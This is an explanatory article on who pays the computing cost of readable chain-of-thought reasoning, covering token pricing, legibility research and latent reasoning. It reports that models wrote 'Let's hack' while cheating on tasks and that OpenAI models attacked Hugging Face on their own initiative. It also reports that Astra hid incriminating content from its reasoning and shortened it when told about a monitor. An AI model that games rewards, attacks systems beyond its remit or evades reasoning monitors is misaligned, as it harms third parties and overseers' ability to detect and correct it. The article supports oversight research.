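# Who pays the extra computing cost of readable AI reasoning

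## Reasoning tokens, legible reasoning and how access to models is sold

A large language model produces text one token at a time, and each token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The text a customer sends, such as a question, a contract or code, counts as input tokens, and the text the model generates counts as output tokens. Companies that sell software developers access to models usually charge for both by the million tokens, with a higher rate for output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for the model of the same name, which the ChatGPT maker released in September 2026.

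The standard design, the Transformer, is a stack of layers that runs once for every token it generates. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, describes tokens passing from the lower layers to the higher ones, with each layer applying its mathematical operations in turn. The next token comes out of the top and goes back in at the bottom for the next run. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes roughly 500 runs, and a filler word uses about as much computing as the word that settles the question.

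Most leading models now write at length before they answer, restating the problem, trying an approach, checking it and perhaps abandoning it. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and its tokens are called reasoning tokens (Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls them thinking tokens). They can outnumber the tokens in the answer. A sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, shows 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, leaving at most 162 for the answer. Hard problems can take tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. OpenAI advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output, because a request that reaches its limit during the reasoning can cost money without returning any visible text.

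Customers control how much a model reasons with an effort setting, which at OpenAI runs from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every level. On the strongest models, customers can turn reasoning down but not off. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none", and according to Anthropic's guide *Thinking*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject any request to disable reasoning. Whether a person could follow the reasoning depends mostly on how the developer built and trained the model, rather than on the effort setting.

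### Why models reason in words

The best-known account of why long reasoning has to appear in the text is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper whose signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Inside a Transformer, information flows upward through the layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the written chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory.

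Korbak and colleagues distinguish why models write out their reasoning from why people can read it. A model could in principle give ordinary tokens meanings that nobody else can decode. But models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and afterwards they mostly keep using words the way people do.

The paper calls this situation fragile. Later training often rewards a model only for correct answers, which does nothing to keep its reasoning in plain English. Developers may also train on the reasoning itself, for instance by penalising length. Some newer designs let a model do more of its work without writing anything. In a "looped" Transformer, Kahn explains, the output of a block of layers goes straight back into the same block, with no text in between, and the model needs less computing. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used this method in Astra. OpenAI's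 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited its use so that the reasoning stayed legible. Length penalties and loops both save computing but can make reasoning harder to follow, so keeping it readable may mean using more computing.

### Legible, visible, faithful, useful

Discussions of "transparent" reasoning conflate four properties that need separate evidence. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue for separating most of them, and Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, suggest ways to measure them.

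| Property | Question | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | Can a person, or another model, follow the text? | Score samples from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), with the grader calibrated against human ratings |
| Visible | Does the customer get to see it? | Look at what the provider returns |
| Faithful | Does it reflect what drove the answer? | Plant a hint that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
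| Useful for oversight | Does reading it help someone catch what they are looking for? | Compare detection with and without the reasoning |

Companies that sell access to AI models normally don't show customers the legible reasoning. No setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Anthropic's recent models return an empty reasoning field by default, and customers who ask for more get a summary written by a different model. OpenAI also withholds the raw text but uses its own monitors to check the reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour across all of Astra's external work with tools, "with significant compute cost". So reasoning can be useful for oversight even when the customer who pays for it can't see it.

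Conversely, reasoning can be visible but hard to follow. After an incident in which its agents misbehaved, OpenAI published passages of their reasoning with "plain-language interpretations" beside them. Davies and Bearman presume that it added the interpretations because readers would have struggled with the original text.

Visible reasoning text may not be faithful either. In one example in its guide, OpenAI asks a model for the capital of France and requests a summary of the reasoning. The summary is a full paragraph that mentions adding a hint of Paris's charm, but the answer is one bare sentence. A capable model hardly needs a paragraph of reasoning to answer this question, and a customer can't tell from the summary whether the underlying reasoning affected the answer.

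Legible text can also be a plausible justification for an answer the model had already settled on. Google DeepMind's alignment researchers think this happens mostly on easy questions, which the model could have answered without the reasoning (gdmalignment, 2026, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*). On hard tasks the model needs the text, so readers have better grounds to expect it to be informative.

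Even readable reasoning with nothing missing can fail to help the reader. Li and colleagues had language models analyse code for security flaws, then gave a jury of three other models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer. The jury gave exactly the right grade to 42% of one model's analyses, while always guessing the most common grade would have been right for 53%. Across the analyses from three models, it marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. One analysis included the claim that null characters hidden inside a string could cause a memory overflow, which is wrong because the functions involved all stop at the same null character. All three jury models accepted the claim, but the human experts did not. The held-out set had only 59 tasks, and a stronger jury might do better, though it would probably also cost more to run.

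The same paper has weaker evidence that reasoning can be faithful without being useful. When the researchers suppressed a pattern of internal activity linked to spotting a vulnerability, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for randomly chosen patterns. The jury still did badly, even though this result hints that the stated reasoning had something to do with the answer.

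In their other experiment, on factual questions with a hint from a supposed authority, a monitor correctly identified the answers that the hint had changed. But a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing to the monitor's success. Seven analyses of the model's internals also found no compact mechanism behind the change, so the reasoning's faithfulness remained unverified. Korbak and colleagues make a better argument, that incomplete reasoning can still reveal a bad plan if it includes that plan.

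### Who wants to read the reasoning, and why providers hide it

People who build and test AI systems want legible reasoning for debugging. When a model fails a test, its reasoning may show that the testing software was broken or that the model had recognised it was being tested. Auditors want legible reasoning as evidence. Davies and Bearman note that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received raw chains of thought from developers for a pilot risk assessment, and want such access to become routine for qualified outsiders.

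The most discussed reason for keeping reasoning readable is that it helps people catch misbehaviour. Models that cheat on a task have often written about it in their reasoning, sometimes in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. OpenAI has since said that its monitoring of reasoning would probably have caught the activity if the monitoring had been running.

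How long this will last is uncertain. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, telling the model about a monitor could be enough to make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Shorter reasoning is cheaper, so this failure would look like a saving on the invoice.

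When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it explained its decision to hide the raw reasoning by citing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to keep the reasoning fit for monitoring. The monitoring argument is that a monitor learns most from reasoning that nobody has trained to be presentable, and that such reasoning may contain things a company does not want to show customers. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training on the reasoning. As someone who builds on these models, he was "not at all happy" about the decision to hide it.

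The commercial worry has proved justified. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI and Google disclosed similar attempts on their models.

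Not all safety researchers want customers to see the reasoning text. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation for or against it. Users could spot and report problems, but a developer embarrassed by what they found might train the reasoning to look harmless, which would make it less useful to everyone. Making reasoning legible and showing it to customers are therefore separate requirements, and a provider could meet one without the other.

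### The chain of payment

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company types a question into a claims program. The firm that wrote the program sends the question to Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud business sells access to other companies' models. Claude generates 3,000 reasoning tokens and a short reply on chips in a data centre. Someone has to pay for the electricity and for the chips, which come from a manufacturer such as Nvidia.

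Money moves the other way. The insurer pays the software firm, perhaps a fixed sum per clerk per month. The software firm pays Amazon, which passes a share to Anthropic, and both companies spend part of their revenue on data centres and chips. The full supply chain runs from chip maker to cloud company, model developer, reseller, business customer and end user.

In practice, companies often skip a step in the supply chain or combine two. Developers also sell directly, to businesses by the token and to individuals by monthly subscription. A cloud company can both rent computing to a developer and resell that developer's model. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and develops its own Gemini models, so it handles much of the supply chain itself. Developers also buy capacity from outside the traditional cloud business, as Anthropic has done in a deal with SpaceX. OpenAI warns that its models on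 Bedrock, which Amazon bills for, may differ in price from the same models bought directly.

Who is worse off when reasoning must be legible depends partly on how access to the model is sold. Suppose Claude could have answered the clerk equally well with 1,000 tokens of private shorthand, but wrote 3,000 tokens of plain English because someone insisted on reasoning they could follow. The extra tokens keep the chips busy for longer, and the clerk waits a little longer for the reply. If the software firm pays by the token, its bill goes up, but it may raise its own price, buy less, or have a contract that leaves the increase with someone else. A cloud company that rents out the chips may gain. The insurer sees no change until its software contract comes up for renewal. The people whom monitoring is supposed to protect may not be customers at all.

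## What makes legible reasoning cost more

The extra cost of legible reasoning is the difference between two ways of doing a task equally well. In one, the model reasons in text that people can follow. The other is the cheapest setup that gets equally good results without such text, perhaps because the model writes in shorthand, keeps its working inside the network or gets by with no reasoning at all. For a given level of quality *q*, such as 90% correct answers, the legibility overhead is

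*overhead(q) = L(q) − A(q)*

where *L(q)* is the computing cost of the legible setup and *A(q)* is that of the cheapest alternative. The overhead can be negative. Legible reasoning is then the cheaper option, and a provider has a commercial reason to use it whether or not anyone wants to read it.

A longer version of the formula keeps the possible causes apart:

*overhead = (legible tokens × cost per token) − (alternative tokens × cost per token) + summaries + monitoring + re-reading*

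Tokens are those the model generates, and the cost per token can differ between the two setups if they use different models. The last three terms cover only the legible setup's extra spending over what the alternative would spend on the same things.

Suppose the insurance clerk's question needs an answer of 300 tokens. In the setup that gets it right with the least computing, the model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning that people can't follow, for a total of 3,300 output tokens. In the legible setup, the same model writes 4,500 reasoning tokens, for a total of 4,800. If summaries, monitoring and re-reading use no computing, the overhead is the computing needed for the extra 1,500 tokens. The 50% increase in reasoning is an assumption to keep the arithmetic simple, not a measurement of any commercial model.

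### Most of the reasoning bill buys better answers

The clerk's firm would have paid for 3,000 of the 4,500 reasoning tokens regardless of legibility, because the answer would have been worse without them. Counting all 4,500 as the cost of legibility would therefore triple the estimate. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a typical example of what reasoning adds to accuracy. Turning on written reasoning in a small, 4-billion-parameter Qwen model added 24.1% to its accuracy and used about 4.5 times the tokens. A customer who wants that accuracy will pay for those tokens even if nobody reads the reasoning. The formula requires answers of equal quality, so it can't use a simple comparison of a model's bills with reasoning on and off.

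Other tokens improve neither quality nor legibility. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for success, usually rewards only the outcome. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer then gets the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000, so nothing in the reward encourages brevity. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) found a lot of repeated, predictable phrasing in reasoning and gave the most common phrases a single token each. The saving was modest, but the reasoning kept all its steps and stayed readable. In eight worked examples from *ExpThink* (2026), a small model trained to be concise got every answer right, while the original model got only three. Because the examples were selected for the paper, they illustrate that rambling can hurt accuracy but are little evidence of how often it does.

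Stronger pressure to shorten reasoning lowers accuracy. The usual way to apply that pressure is to subtract a penalty from the training reward for every token. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tested three penalty strengths and found that the stronger ones lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. Early in training, shorter responses were also more accurate, but that advantage faded as the easy cuts ran out. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a drastic case, in which a penalty cut a 1-billion-parameter model's average response on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 78.4 tokens to 29.4. Accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Asking for brevity in the prompt also has limits. In *From Long to Lean* (2025), token use fell as the requested budget shrank, then rose again once the budget became too small.

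So readable reasoning can be trimmed, but only up to a point. A fair measure of the overhead would compare the two setups after developers had worked equally hard to trim both, but most of the studies that follow don't do this.

### Plain language against shorthand and hidden steps

The largest published gaps come from training models to reason in something other than language. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) of IBM gave existing models 64 new tokens with no meaning in any human language, and trained the models to reason in sequences of at most 128 of these tokens. During part of the training, the model could use a written chain of thought when producing the new tokens, but only the new tokens when producing the answer, so they had to contain the useful information. Reinforcement learning then favoured sequences that led to good answers. The table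 compares two versions of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, one trained this way and the other trained to reason in words. Token counts include the answer.

| Test | Score in words | Tokens | Score in new tokens | Tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 | 11.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 | 7.9 |
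| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 | 4.3 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition maths) | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 | 2.7 |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 58.4 | 496 | 60.8 | 225 | 2.2 |

The small loss of accuracy in maths explains little of the gap. An earlier stage of the word-based training scored 89.8% on MATH-500, slightly below the new tokens, and still used 1,522 tokens. But nobody had tried to shorten the word-based reasoning. Doing so might have closed part of the gap, since Qwen3-8B trained on answers alone reached 85.8% with 394 tokens. The ratio also shrinks to 2.7 on AIME, the test where the model did worst. Customers who pay for long reasoning mostly have hard problems, so this lower ratio may matter more to them.

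Other methods use latent reasoning, in which the model passes its internal state, a long list of numbers, from one step to the next instead of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Sep-Latent* (2026) reports about 5.5 tokens per problem, compared with more than 23 for written reasoning, but problems that take only 23 tokens of reasoning are very different from those in commercial use. *OneLatent* (2026) compressed reasoning on logic puzzles more than 80-fold but did less well on arithmetic. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) reduced the text written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 24.1% and raised its accuracy by 7.1 points. The 24.1% figure excludes the latent steps, which also take computing.

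*LaTER* (2026) comes closest to the clerk's example. Its model explores a problem in latent steps, then switches to ordinary text to check the result and write the answer. It solved 80.0% of AIME 2025, far more than Qwen3-8B did in either mode in the IBM study, and used one third fewer tokens than normal written reasoning. At that rate, 4,500 tokens of written reasoning would shrink to 3,000, so the written version uses 50% more, as the example assumes. The 50% figure is therefore plausible for hard problems, though it rests on one research model whose reasoning is still partly readable.

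Token counts can also exaggerate the saving in computing. The clearest evidence is from Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform, which uses a language model to work out what its users might want to buy. According to the *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026), its engineers first trained the model on written reasoning and then taught it to replace about 2,700 tokens of that reasoning with ten latent ones. The share of correct predictions about which kinds of product people would click on was 0.3050 without reasoning, 0.3508 with written reasoning and 0.3462 with latent reasoning, so the latent version kept about 90% of the improvement. The report gives a 200-fold reduction in reasoning tokens, but total output per user, including the predictions, fell 23-fold, from 2,840 tokens to 122. The time to process 1,000 users on the same hardware, which is the closest of the three figures to a measure of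 the computing used, fell by a factor of about 3.5, from 1,020 seconds to 295.

Making a model's solutions legible can also lower accuracy instead of using more tokens. In a prover-verifier game, a model is rewarded for solutions that a weaker model can verify, which is meant to make them easy to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tested this on 1,024 maths problems. A model trained only to get the right answer scored 57.0%, and one trained with a version of that game scored 22.3%. The paper's remedy is to let the solver write solutions in any form and train a separate "translator" to rewrite them so the verifier can check them. This brought accuracy back to 56.9%, but it takes extra computing because the translator has to write a second text for every problem. The researchers didn't test whether people found the translations easier to follow.

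### A smaller model that writes more

Safety researchers sometimes use "monitorability tax" to mean the performance or computing that a developer gives up to keep a model easy to monitor. One example is using a smaller model and having it reason for longer. Smaller models tend to have fewer layers, so they can do less reasoning between written tokens and have to write out more of their work on hard problems. Each token also takes less computing, since computing per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters the model uses. The smaller model uses more computing overall if the extra tokens outweigh the savings on each one.

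Multiplying billions of parameters by tokens gives a rough measure of the compute used in the IBM results. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B reasoning in words used 8 × 1,671, or about 13,400 units. The 4-billion-parameter version, also reasoning in words, scored 91.2% with 1,523 tokens, or about 6,100 units. Qwen3-8B with the new tokens scored 90.8% with about 1,150 units. At roughly 91% accuracy, then, moving the legible reasoning to the smaller model cuts its compute from nearly twelve times that of the illegible alternative to a little over five times. But the illegible alternative can also run on the smaller model, which scored 89.8% with the new tokens using about 560 units.

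*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) ranked twelve open models by length of reasoning, and the smaller Qwen model tied with the larger one. Average lengths ranged from 686 tokens for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to 5,716 for a 32-billion-parameter Nvidia model. How a developer trained a model seems to affect length more than the model's size does.

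### Summaries, monitors and stored reasoning

Summaries add the cost of having a second model read the reasoning and write a shorter version. In *Less is More Tokens* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o condensed reasoning by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 from an average of 4,702 tokens to 983, a 79% reduction. When asked for numbered steps, it achieved only a 55% reduction. At the 79% rate, a summary of the clerk's 4,500 reasoning tokens would take about 940 tokens, which is substantial compared with an overhead of 1,500. Those summaries had to preserve the essential reasoning, so one that gives a customer only the gist could be much shorter. This cost comes more from hiding the reasoning than from making it legible, because a provider that showed customers the readable original would not need a summary.

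Monitoring costs depend on how long the reasoning is, how large the monitoring model is and what share of the traffic it checks. Reading costs less per token than writing, because a model can read a whole text in parallel but has to write one token at a time. A monitor no larger than the model it watches can therefore read the clerk's 4,800 tokens and return a one-word verdict for much less than it cost to generate those tokens. Korbak and colleagues suggest more thorough monitors, which would reason at length themselves or question the model about what it has done, and these would cost more. OpenAI describes its own monitoring costs as "significant" without saying how large they are.

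A developer who shortens a model's reasoning may also lose some of the saving by having to pay for a stronger model to monitor it. Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 samples of reasoning from the twelve models, on maths, graduate science and law-school logic questions. They gave two much weaker models progressively longer opening portions of each sample and recorded how often the weak models could finish the problem correctly. The most accurate of the twelve, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, wrote fairly concise reasoning and came eleventh for usefulness to the weak models. Across all twelve, accuracy and usefulness had a weak negative correlation (−0.39). One exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was among the most accurate and ranked first for usefulness, but was also one of the wordiest. The usefulness measure gave some indication of how well weak monitors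 could verify solutions in maths and logic, but less for questions that depend on facts.

Stored reasoning costs money in two ways. First, while a model generates text, it keeps intermediate results for every token so far in fast memory. These results are called the key-value cache, and long reasoning makes the cache take up space that could serve other customers. *OneLatent* notes that when a single latent token replaces the reasoning, the cache grows mainly with the answer. Second, if the provider keeps the clerk's reasoning in the conversation, the legible version adds 1,500 tokens for the model to process again at each later turn, or 15,000 over ten turns. Reusing the cached results avoids much of that computing but takes up memory between turns.

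Taobao's previous system re-read a user's whole history on every pass, about 55,000 tokens for very active users, and this took about 95% of the computing in its analysis of what users wanted. The new version keeps condensed notes instead and uses 44.2% of the computing the old one did (33.4% to read the notes and recent activity, and 10.8% to keep the notes up to date). The histories are records of shopping, not of reasoning, but re-reading long reasoning adds computing in the same way. The notes are also in plain language (one describes a dedicated fan of a K-pop group), so most of the saving was available without giving up legibility.

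Compressing text further, until only a model can read it, has diminishing returns. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) tested BabelTele, a method that rewrites background material in a dense form not meant for people. Mild compression sometimes shortened the model's later reasoning. Extreme compression generally lengthened it, presumably because the evidence was harder to extract, and the extra reasoning offset part of the saving.

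### The objection that models are already legible

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) provides good evidence that today's models reason in readable language without anyone making them. If they do, legibility might seem to require almost no extra computing. The paper scores reasoning from 0 to 4 on two measures. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning unaided, in the language of the question. Coverage is whether the reasoning contains every step that person would need to reach the same answer. Asked for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, a model that writes only that it must compute the square root of 25 gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage. Correct reasoning in German after an English question gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

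The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the grader. To test it, they damaged good samples by encoding them, rewriting them in an invented language or deleting steps, and the relevant score fell each time. They then used it to grade five models on hard science questions, maths questions and abstract puzzles, including only each model's correct answers. The table shows average scores as percentages of the maximum.

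| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader, the results were similar, though Qwen3's legibility dropped to 93.6. The models are from 2025. Emmons and colleagues advise developers not to train on these measures, since a model could learn to write whatever the grader scores highly.

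DeepSeek-R1's near-perfect score in the table did not come entirely by default. Its forerunner, R1-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning alone, and its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) recounts that this made the reasoning more readable but the model's performance worse.

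The larger problem with the objection is that the scores don't measure cost. The graders didn't mark models down for wordiness or for exploring dead ends, so a rambling 10,000-token solution and a concise 1,000-token one can both get full marks. The scores also don't show what the cheapest alternative would cost, which is half of the formula. Suppose the clerk's legible model, which uses 4,500 reasoning tokens, is the cheapest that gets the question right. The overhead is then at most zero. If a rival releases a model that does equally well with 3,000 tokens of unreadable reasoning, at the same cost per token, the overhead becomes 1,500 tokens. The legible model and everyone's bills are unchanged, but insisting on legibility now means turning down a cheaper option.

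### Whether a deployed model offers a cheaper illegible option

Taobao's system is such a model, for one narrow task. It runs on the platform's home page, reasons in latent tokens and predicts about as well as the version that writes out its reasoning, at a fraction of the computing cost. However, customers can't buy it for general use, and it only partly gives up legibility, because it can turn its latent tokens back into readable text on request. If that worked reliably, legibility would require extra computing only when somebody wanted to read the reasoning. But the model reconstructs the text from the user's data, the latent tokens and its own final prediction, and because it already has the prediction, the text may be a justification made up afterwards. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) found that simple methods could often recover the correct reasoning from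 latent tokens when a model was right, but less readily when it was wrong, which is when an overseer mostly needs it.

Among general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the obvious candidate because it reportedly uses loops, which improved its performance according to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that loops appeal commercially because a developer can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. To support OpenAI's assurance that Astra's reasoning stayed legible, its chief scientist, Pachocki, said that the depth of the model's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth is how far a model can get in one step before it has to write something down, and GPT-4, from 2023, couldn't get far. Hashim infers that Astra must still write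 out much of its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability, which includes an external evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute.

Astra may therefore have given up a little legibility for efficiency, but outsiders have no loop-free version to compare it with. On the public evidence, no general-purpose model on sale offers illegible reasoning that is both as good as legible reasoning and cheaper. For hard tasks, the 3,000-token alternative in the clerk's example is still hypothetical.

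Easy tasks are different because the cheaper alternative is no reasoning at all. A model can name the capital of France just as well with its effort setting at "none", so anyone who leaves reasoning on to have a record pays for all of it as overhead. That record may be of little use if the text only justifies an answer the model already had. The strongest models always reason, so their customers can avoid the cost only by choosing another model.

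## Who is billed for reasoning tokens

Customers who pay by the token pay the same rate for a model's reasoning as for its answers. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* labels the output price of every Gemini 4 model "response and reasoning". OpenAI's *Pricing* lists one output price per model, with no separate line for reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, every token Claude uses while thinking counts as output. Raising the effort setting at OpenAI increases the bill only because the model generates more tokens.

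A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, uses the same numbers as the insurance clerk's question. According to one reply, if a model uses 3,000 reasoning tokens and returns a 300-token answer, OpenAI charges for about 3,300 output tokens. The exact count can be slightly higher because the model may generate other tokens that the customer doesn't see.

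The table shows standard prices per million tokens in December 2026. Cached input is text the provider has already processed and saved the results for, so reusing it takes little computing.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output, including reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
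| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $0.075 | $7.50 |

The Fable prices are from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the Astra prices are from TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory. Both models cost a fifth less than their predecessors, which were priced at $10 for input and $50 for output. Google's prices went up when a promotion ended on 30 November. The promotion had given customers back half of what they spent on Carbon and Argon as credits, which brought the output price down to $10. All three companies also sell faster or slower service at other prices, which also cover both reasoning and answers.

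The Chinese company DeepSeek also charged a single rate, $2.19 per million output tokens, when it released its R1 model in January 2025. But DeepSeek returned the complete reasoning, so its customers could read all the output tokens they paid for.

### The clerk's question at December prices

In the running example, the cheapest setup that answers the clerk's question correctly generates 3,300 output tokens, and the legible one generates 4,800. At Claude Fable 5.2's rate of $40 per million output tokens, these cost $0.132 and $0.192 respectively, excluding input. If the claims program handles a million such questions a month, legible reasoning adds $60,000 to the monthly bill. The software firm that wrote the program receives the invoice, which the insurer and the clerk never see.

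The bill rises by 45%, not the full 50% by which reasoning grows, because the answer stays the same length. The 50% is an assumption, and the extra cost is proportional to it. If legible reasoning were only 10% longer, the extra 300 tokens per question would cost $12,000 a month.

The bill depends on the price per token as well as the number of tokens. An extra 1,500 tokens per question would cost $30,000 a month on Gemini 4 Carbon and $11,250 on Hydrogen, although the two models would probably need different amounts of reasoning to answer correctly. The same tokens would have cost $15,000 on Carbon in November, when the promotion was still running. The output price of Gemini 3.8 Flash, an older and cheaper model, will also double on 1 January 2027, from $3.75 to $7.50.

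Some customers pay more because of where their data must be processed or how much of it they send. Anthropic charges 1.1 times the normal price for processing that stays in the United States, which would raise the $60,000 to $66,000. OpenAI and Google have similar 10% surcharges for processing in a particular region. For GPT-6.2 Astra, TrustList reports that a request with more than 272,000 input tokens is billed at one and a half times the usual rate for all its output. If the clerk attached a claims file that long, the 1,500 extra reasoning tokens would cost 9 cents instead of 6.

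### Full price for text the customer can't read

Anthropic's documents give the most detail about what customers pay for and what they receive. Their sample usage record shows 25 input tokens and 348 output tokens, with 312 of the output tokens used for thinking and about 36 for the answer. By default, a customer using a recent Claude model would receive the answer and an empty reasoning field, and pay for all 348 output tokens. If the customer requests a summary of the reasoning, it appears in that field at no extra charge.

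| Text | What the customer receives | What Anthropic charges |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | Nothing readable | Output rate, full length |
| Summary of the reasoning | The summary, if requested | Nothing |
| Progress updates between tool calls | A shortened version, if requested | Output rate, full length |
| Answer | The whole text | Output rate |
| Reasoning from earlier turns | Nothing readable | Input rate, on most recent models |

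Some Claude models write short progress updates while working as agents, for instance that they have found the cause of a bug and are about to edit a file. Unlike reasoning, these updates are meant for the person watching, but Anthropic still shortens them, usually to a sentence or two, and charges for the original length.

Each reply includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer's software sends this copy back on the next turn so that Anthropic's servers can decrypt it and Claude can continue where it left off. The software firm in the example would therefore be paying for reasoning that it stores and sends back but can't read.

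Customers pay for all of the model's reasoning, including any the question didn't need, and have limited control over its length. Claude decides for each request whether to think and for how long, and the effort setting guides that decision without fixing a number of tokens. Written instructions can also help, though Anthropic warns that telling its small Haiku 5.5 model to answer without deliberating doesn't reliably reduce thinking. The only hard limit is a cap on the combined length of the reasoning and the answer. A cap that is too low can cut off the answer, and because it applies to each request separately, it doesn't limit the total cost of a task in which an agent makes many requests.

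The same applies to some reasoning that produces no answer, such as when an OpenAI request hits its cap before the answer begins. Google normally charges only for successful requests, but since 13 November 2026 it has made an exception for Gemini 4. If an output exceeds 32,000 tokens and the connection then times out, the customer pays for the tokens it can still retrieve. Gemini 4 can generate up to a million tokens in one request, which would cost $20 on Carbon, and until November Google bore the loss when such a request failed.

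### Paying again to keep earlier reasoning

Anthropic also charges for old reasoning on its newer models. Each time a conversation continues, the model reads everything said so far, and the customer pays for that text as input. Older Claude models dropped the reasoning from previous turns, so customers paid for it once. Opus models since 4.5, Sonnet models since 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and all the Fable and Mythos models keep it by default. Customers can clear it, but then the model can't refer to its earlier reasoning.

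The size of this second charge depends almost entirely on caching. Suppose the clerk asks ten follow-up questions, and each time Claude re-reads the 1,500 extra tokens from its first answer. At Fable's normal input price of $8 per million, those 15,000 tokens cost $0.12, twice the $0.06 it cost to generate the original 1,500. At the cached price of $0.20 per million, they cost $0.003. If all eleven answers needed 1,500 extra tokens of reasoning, and Claude re-read all the earlier reasoning each time, the re-reading would cost $0.66 without a cache, the same as generating the reasoning. With a cache, it would cost less than 2 cents. The cached figures leave out the extra charge for writing text to the cache.

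Customers can easily lose the cached price by accident. In Anthropic's demonstration, a program asks Claude a series of questions about a passage of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. For the second question, Claude reads 3,546 tokens from the cache. For the third, the program lowers the effort setting from medium to low, and Claude has to process and store all 3,546 tokens again. This happens because Anthropic puts the effort level into the text that the model reads, so changing it makes the old cache unusable. A customer who lowers effort to save on reasoning could lose the discount on the whole conversation, which at Fable's prices means paying 40 times as much for input. Anthropic is testing a way to change effort for a single message without losing the cache.

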